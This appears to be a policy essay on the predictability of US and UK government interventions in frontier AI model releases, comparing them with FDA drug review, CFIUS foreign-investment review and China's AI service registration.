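British testers face a milder version of the same problem. Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband the department that housed UK AISI, according to Computer Weekly. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to ensure that the institute kept its momentum.

A founding statute would make the US centre harder to abolish. The House science committee unanimously approved such a bill, H.R. 9363, in June, but it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first. A statute that only established the centre would still let an administration remove its director, halt its reports or leave it short of staff.

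A fixed term for the director would protect against some of this, if the law also limited the grounds for dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, yet Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single head of a powerful agency from dismissal at will. CAISSI's director is a more junior official with no regulatory power, so Congress may be freer to restrict dismissal, but a court could disagree.

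A duty to publish might work better than a fixed term for the director. If the law required an unclassified summary of every completed review by a set date, officials who wanted to suppress a finding would have to miss the deadline or falsify the summary. They could still dismiss the director, but that wouldn't remove the duty.

### Depending on industry for staff

Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, or could earn much more by joining one. Kratsios told Congress in July that this makes recruitment difficult, and he wants talented people to come to the centre for "tours of duty". Some of UK AISI's staff use the same phrase, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there.

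Short tours bring in up-to-date skills but make it harder to treat similar cases alike. If everyone stays for exactly two years, half the staff at any time have been there for less than a year. By the summer of 2028, nobody who tested Fable 5's safeguards would still be there to explain their judgments. Good written records and a core of permanent staff would reduce this loss.

Ties to a company can also distort a finding, because a tester may go easy on a former employer or a company she hopes to join. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. In May, Anthropic looked likely to be worth about 225 times its value at the start of 2023, so even a small stake, had he kept one, could have given him a strong interest in its success.

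Suspicion of bias can do damage even when there is no bias. If the officials who blamed the Anthropic feud were right, the White House removed CAISI's director in April largely because of where he used to work. Clear rules would have given him a better defence. They could require testers on secondment to sell their shares in AI developers, to stay out of reviews of their former employer for a year or two, and to wait before joining a company whose model they had tested. Each rule would put off some good candidates, the waiting period most of all, so the government would probably have to pay more to fill the posts. It could also borrow testers from the federally funded research centres, whose staff don't depend on developers' money.

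Rules for individual testers don't cover larger ties between companies and governments. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits for British biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits won't go to UK AISI, but they are worth more than the new money the government promised the institute in the same package. Ministers who rely on the credits may not want the institute to publish a damaging report about either company.

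## Whether interventions become predictable as cases accumulate

Outsiders can't read the rules that the US government applies to frontier models, so they have to learn from past cases. Optimists expect this to be enough, because each intervention shows what worries officials and what satisfies them. They expect officials to settle into a way of handling such cases, and developers to start meeting likely demands before officials make them. On this view, the confusion of June 2026 arose because the process was new, and later interventions should be easier to predict.

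Much of the common law did develop this way. English and American judges built up the law of negligence from decisions about particular accidents, with no statute to tell them what "reasonable care" meant. But they heard a great many cases, and they had other advantages that AI review may lack. The optimistic argument depends on four conditions:

- There are enough cases. Two or three decisions fit too many explanations.
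- Officials publish their reasons. A developer that sees only the outcome has to guess which fact mattered.
- The decision-makers are stable, or their successors follow what they did.
- The danger changes more slowly than the practice. If models gain new abilities between one case and the next, officials keep facing problems that no earlier case covers.

### How a vague standard becomes a firm rule

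In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow explains when it makes sense to wait for cases and when it is better to write the rule first. He separates rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, because officials set the limit before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an "excessive speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver went too fast. Lutnick was applying a standard when he returned Mythos to companies because "appropriate safeguards" were in place.

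A court can turn part of a standard into a rule by deciding a case. If a judge rules that 70 miles an hour is excessive on a wet road, and other judges follow her, the next driver knows one speed to avoid. But she has to give the speed and the rain as her reasons. If she only fines the driver, the next one can't tell whether the speed, the rain or rudeness to the police officer made the difference. After the order against Fable 5, other developers couldn't tell which reason had made the difference, because officials gave reporters several, including Anthropic's attitude.

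Kaplow's main argument is that a rule is better than a standard when many people will face the same question. Officials do more work to write a rule, because they have to study the problem in advance, but they save everyone from having to work out what a standard means each time.

An example with invented figures shows why the speed of AI progress matters more to this argument than the number of interventions. Suppose the developer and officials spend $1 million on lawyers and tests at each release to work out what "appropriate" means. Every developer that has to guess bears this cost, including those that officials leave alone. A well-tested threshold for restricting models costs $10 million to develop and cuts the spending to $200,000 a release, so it pays for itself after 13 releases. If 15 models a year raise the question, that takes less than a year. But if models improve so quickly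 that officials need a new threshold every six months, each one covers only seven or eight releases and never pays for itself.

Kaplow also points out that how detailed a law is and when officials decide what it means are separate questions. A published rule can be more detailed than a single crude number. The jailbreak scale that developers are drafting, for example, has four criteria and would still count as a rule if officials committed to it beforehand.

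Executive Order 14409 is harder to classify as a rule or a standard. The Congressional Research Service notes that it left officials to define a covered frontier model. The resulting threshold is a rule for officials who know it, but it works like a standard for a developer that doesn't, because the developer can learn what it means only by asking about a particular model. Officials don't publish their answers, so one developer's case can't become a rule for others.

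### What two interventions in fifteen releases can show

Suppose developers release 15 frontier models in a year and officials intervene in two of the releases, a rate of 13%. If every release carries the same risk and the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.7% to 40.5%. The chance of seeing two or more interventions would be about one in forty if the true rate were 1.7%, as would the chance of seeing two or fewer if it were 40.5%.

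A developer can't plan much with a range that wide. It could reasonably ignore a risk near the bottom of the range, but it should warn every customer before every launch if the risk is near the top. Ten years at the same rate, with 20 interventions in 150 releases, would narrow the range to about 8% to 20%, but officials, models and laws probably wouldn't all stay the same for that long.

A short period without interventions is also weak evidence that they are rare. If ten releases in a row pass without one, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 26%, because even at that rate ten quiet releases in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

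A developer who knew the exact rate still wouldn't know which models are at risk. Suppose an analyst records ten yes-or-no facts about each release, such as whether the developer was in court against the government or whether a competitor had complained. Assume that none of them influences officials and that each is true of half of all releases. Each fact then has a one-in-four chance of being true of both interventions, so two or three of the ten would look like triggers by luck. With six interventions, the chance that a given fact is true of all of them falls to one in 64, so usually none of the ten would look like a trigger.

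The 13 releases without an intervention would help the analyst rule out some of the false leads, but only if she knew the same facts about them as about the others. The public hears least about reviews that end without an intervention.

### Scoring a developer's forecasts

Developers could measure whether interventions are becoming more predictable by recording, before each release, the probability that officials will intervene within 90 days. An outside organisation would hold each forecast and publish it later.

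Weather forecasters have long used the Brier score to grade forecasts of this kind. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where an intervention counts as 1 and no intervention as 0. A forecast of 60% therefore scores 0.16 if officials intervene and 0.36 if they don't. Lower scores are better. Here is how three forecasters would do in the year with 15 releases and two interventions:

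| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every release | 0.25 |
| 13% for every release | 0.12 |
| 60% for the two releases where officials intervened, 5% for the other 13 | 0.02 |

The forecaster who always says 13% knows how often officials intervene but not why. The useful measure is how far developers can beat that forecaster's score. Developers' raw scores could mislead, because if officials intervened in only one of 15 releases, someone who always said 7% would score 0.06 without understanding officials any better.

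Developers could also forecast the other parts of an intervention, such as when it will end. They could give a range of dates for each case, then track how wide the ranges are and how often the real date falls inside them. Customers could make the same forecasts. If developers' scores improved and customers' did not, officials would have become more predictable only to the companies that talk to them.

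A developer that expects an intervention may change its plans to avoid one, which can make a correct forecast look wrong. It should therefore forecast what would happen if it released the model as planned, and leave the forecast unscored if it then changes the plan, although this excludes some of the most informative cases. Scores for a single year would also be noisy. With 15 releases, one unexpected intervention after a forecast of 5% would add 0.06 to the average score, so several developers would have to pool their forecasts for a few years to show a meaningful trend.

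### US drug approval

Older review systems give a better idea of what becomes predictable with practice. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews, and the agency commits to deadlines. For most new drugs, it aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review, and on 90% of priority applications within six.

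The FDA usually meets its deadlines for reviewing applications. According to its *Performance Report to Congress*, it met all ten of its review goals for submissions received in fiscal 2024, and when it wrote the report it could still meet eight of the ten for fiscal 2025. Preliminary figures show that about 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from fiscal 2024 won approval in the first round, so a company can tell its investors roughly when the FDA will decide but can't be sure the application will be approved.

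The deadlines came under strain in 2025, when thousands of staff left the FDA. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025) reports a bank's analysis that the agency missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter, up from an average of 4%. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) reports a count by Endpoints News, which found that only two of the 53 novel drugs approved that year took more than 12 months to review. Both analyses may be right, because the Endpoints count leaves out drugs that the FDA refused or was still reviewing, and a review can miss a six-month deadline by months and still finish within 12.

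The FDA was much slower to publish its reasons. When it refuses an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 of these letters and argued that secrecy had led companies "to repeatedly make similar mistakes". But Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most of the letters were already public, and that all of them were for drugs the agency later approved.

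The bigger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) notes that the public had never had access to letters of this kind. In April 2026 the agency paused publication after an unnamed company petitioned against it, and it resumed in July with 14 letters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). The FDA has proposed a rule that would give the policy a firmer legal basis.

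The FDA's long practice didn't guarantee predictable outcomes either. In July 2025 the agency refused to approve a regenerative medicine for the third time in a month, and Pink Sheet's *User Fee Goal Dates* reported that it appeared to be revisiting earlier agreements about accelerated approval. Replimune and Capricor, two of the companies refused around that time, found the decisions surprising, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2025). They had decades of FDA decisions to study, but past decisions are a poor guide when officials change their approach.

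Reviewers of AI models could copy the FDA's deadlines and its yearly count of how many it met, but its experience would be much harder to copy. The FDA completed 3,691 review actions on submissions from fiscal 2024 alone, while CAISI by its own count had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. A drug also stays the same molecule throughout a trial, and companies know years in advance that they must prove it safe and effective.

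### US review of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a closer match because it judges national-security risks largely in secret. This group of agencies, led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Companies file most cases voluntarily, but the committee can open a case itself if they don't.

By law, CFIUS has 45 days to review a full notice and up to 45 more to investigate, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. If the case goes to the president, he must publicly announce his decision within another 15 days, so the whole process takes at most 120 days. Companies with a simpler case can file a short declaration and get a response in 30 days.

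Officials must not disclose what companies tell them, or that the companies filed. The public gets statistics rather than reasons, in a yearly report that HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) describes as unclassified and anonymised. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 records 207 full notices. The committee investigated 114 of them and cleared 15 on condition that the companies reduced the risk. Two transactions led to a presidential decision. Including short declarations, CFIUS cleared 67% of cases in the first period of review. A foreign buyer can therefore predict the timetable and knows that few cases reach the president.

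Reviews can still take longer than the official calendar suggests. Companies withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and filed again in 51 cases, which starts a new review period. Gaps in government funding also stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley, found that the committee still generally cleared transactions within historic averages. But the official 67% leaves out the days when the clock was stopped, which a buyer arranging a loan still had to wait through.

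*The Evolving Art of the Deal*, by the law firm Dechert, called the climate "relatively predictable" for "well-counseled transactions" when discussing the 2024 figures. Dechert sells such counsel, but the qualification is informative because lawyers who handle many filings learn what officials ask for and accept, although none of it is published. Accumulated practice therefore makes CFIUS more predictable, mainly for those who can pay an experienced adviser.

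That would be hard to reproduce for AI. CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, from companies in dozens of countries, so a specialist sees many cases and published statistics don't reveal which companies were involved. Only five American developers are known to have testing agreements with CAISI. If officials disclosed in a yearly report that they had restricted one model for 18 days, readers would know which one.

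CFIUS also offers a protection that AI developers lack. Once it clears a transaction, it normally can't reopen the case unless the companies gave it false information or seriously broke an agreement. Fable 5 had no such protection, although government testers had examined it before launch. A similar protection for models would need an exception for new jailbreaks, because people can discover them in a model that hasn't changed. Lutnick could have used that exception in June. But the protection could still stop officials from restricting a model over a weakness they knew about and accepted before launch.

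### China's registration of generative AI services

China registers hundreds of AI services a year and publishes the main test. Under rules from 2023, a public generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解, 任 and 周 (2026) trace similar duties to a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms.

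A technical standard from February 2024 set out what the assessment should contain. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the service's answers to a random sample must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. A national standard followed in 2025 and took effect that November.

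*China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) reports that 446 services completed national filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748. *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) reports another 48 for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert also reports 72 for March and April. These additions bring the total to 868 through April 2026.

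A provider in China can run the main tests itself and see whether it reaches the pass marks. It can't estimate its chance of success from the register of services that completed the process, because the register omits those that officials turned away or left waiting. Whether a service reaches the pass marks also depends on what an assessor considers acceptable, which in China includes political judgements.

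Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, sees a similarity between China and the United States in that both governments want to examine powerful models before release, but stresses that China's system is tied to controlling information. The comparison fails on this point because officials can list the content they forbid, so a provider can train its service to avoid it, whereas nobody can list all the ways a model might break into a network. A clear rule can still be objectionable, as China's is to anyone who opposes political censorship.

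In all three systems, the procedure became easier to predict than the decision, but not through cases alone. The FDA's deadlines came with a law, Congress wrote CFIUS's timetable into statute, and China published its test. Hundreds or thousands of cases a year then filled in some of the detail. This is evidence against the strong form of the optimistic argument, that practice makes written rules unnecessary.

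### The US record from 2024 to 2026

The American record on AI models is short and uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first testing agreements in August 2024, and the US government is not publicly known to have intervened in a release until spring 2026. A developer that extrapolated from those 20 months or so would have expected no interventions in 2026, but there were four known ones between spring and September, three of them involving Anthropic. Practice changed at about the time that models became able to carry out long cyberattacks by themselves, which is consistent with the danger changing faster than the practice.

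Model capabilities are still changing fast. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task a model can handle grows about sixfold in a year, so a decision about this year's model may not help much in predicting the decision about next year's. Among the decision-makers, Lutnick and Cairncross have stayed, but CAISI has had three leaders since April. Publishing technical thresholds is the condition most within officials' control and the one they have done least to meet. They haven't published a threshold for any of the four interventions.

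The answers to the four questions of predictability are not equally poor.

Developers now have a rough idea of what triggers an intervention. Officials worry most about strong hacking ability in closed American models, and about ways around the safeguards. But nobody outside the government can say how strong a model must be, or how serious a bypass, to trigger one. GPT-5.6 Sol had a limited launch at the government's request. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated as more dangerous, launched two months later without any publicly known government delay. Better safeguards, the new framework or a private understanding with officials could explain the difference. Senator Schiff's office asked in its letter how officials would ensure "consistent, risk-based treatment across developers with comparable capabilities". Outsiders can't check whether these two models were treated consistently, because they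 don't know which explanation is right.

The timing is somewhat more predictable for developers that use the August framework, because they know government access lasts up to 30 days and can ask officials about the rest. There is no such guide to interventions after launch, and customers can't tell from published information how long a model has to be on sale before the risk fades.

The most consistent feature of the four cases is that officials wanted to limit who could get a model. A developer could reasonably prepare for another such demand by keeping lists of approved users and having a way to check nationality. The scale of the demand is much harder to foresee, since it has ranged from 70 organisations to every foreigner in the world.

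How an intervention ends is its least predictable part. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13, but two cases are too few to show that two to three weeks is normal. If the next restriction comes from the same process, there is only a one-in-three chance that its length will fall between those two, because any of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. In June, even the stated conditions for ending the restriction changed within a day.

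No second order like the one in June is known. OpenAI has since limited Astra's cyber functions at launch, and Anthropic has promised government testers earlier access. Optimists can point out that these events are consistent with developers adapting before officials ask, though OpenAI's own safety policy could also explain its caution.

However, the rules become harder to learn when developers adapt to them successfully. When a developer holds back a function that officials might have objected to, nobody finds out whether they would have. Few interventions in 2027 could mean that developers and officials agree on where the limits are, or that every developer is staying well inside limits it can't see. Forecasts could help to distinguish these explanations. Developers that understood the limits could predict which of their abandoned plans officials would have blocked, and officials could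 be asked to check some of those predictions in confidence.

### Whether some unpredictability is useful

Officials might not want their interventions to be fully predictable. A developer that isn't sure where the threshold is may leave a safety margin instead of stopping just below it. Officials also need to be able to respond to dangers that nobody has thought of, and a hostile government would find it harder to plan around a review whose outcome it can't predict.

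The argument about margins is sound when the developer's own precautions reduce its risk of a restriction. Suppose a restriction would cost a developer $100 million, and each week of work on safeguards costs $10 million. If the developer knows that officials require three weeks of work, it does three. If it doesn't know the requirement, it might estimate a 50% chance of a restriction after three weeks of work, 30% after four, 15% after five and 8% after six. The fourth week then saves an expected $20 million, the fifth $15 million and the sixth $7 million. Only the fourth and fifth save more than they cost, so the developer stops after five weeks, two more than if it had known the requirement.

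If the developer instead thinks the risk of a restriction is 20% whatever it does, because officials react to news stories or to how much they like the company, that risk gives it no reason to do more work on safeguards. It would do better to spend the money on lobbying. Uncertainty about where the limit lies can make a developer more careful, but uncertainty about whether safeguards matter makes it less careful. When officials cited Anthropic's attitude in June, they gave other developers some reason to think that goodwill counts for as much as safety.

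Extra caution also hurts developers and blocks some users' harmless requests. The five senators warned in their letter that developers might "divert resources away from frontier work" if they couldn't predict restrictions. How much of this has happened is unknown.

Reviewers can get most of the benefit of unpredictability without hiding the rules. Police don't announce where they will test drivers for alcohol, but the legal limit is public. Tax inspectors choose some returns at random, and taxpayers still know what they owe. AI reviewers could likewise publish what leads to a restriction, but vary their secret test questions from model to model and retest some models without warning after launch. An emergency power with a time limit would let them deal with new dangers.

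Users have an even stronger claim to predictability than developers. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records doesn't control the model's safeguards, so keeping the hospital uncertain about government intervention can't make the model safer. That uncertainty can only lead the hospital to pay for a backup or choose a model that no American official can withdraw.
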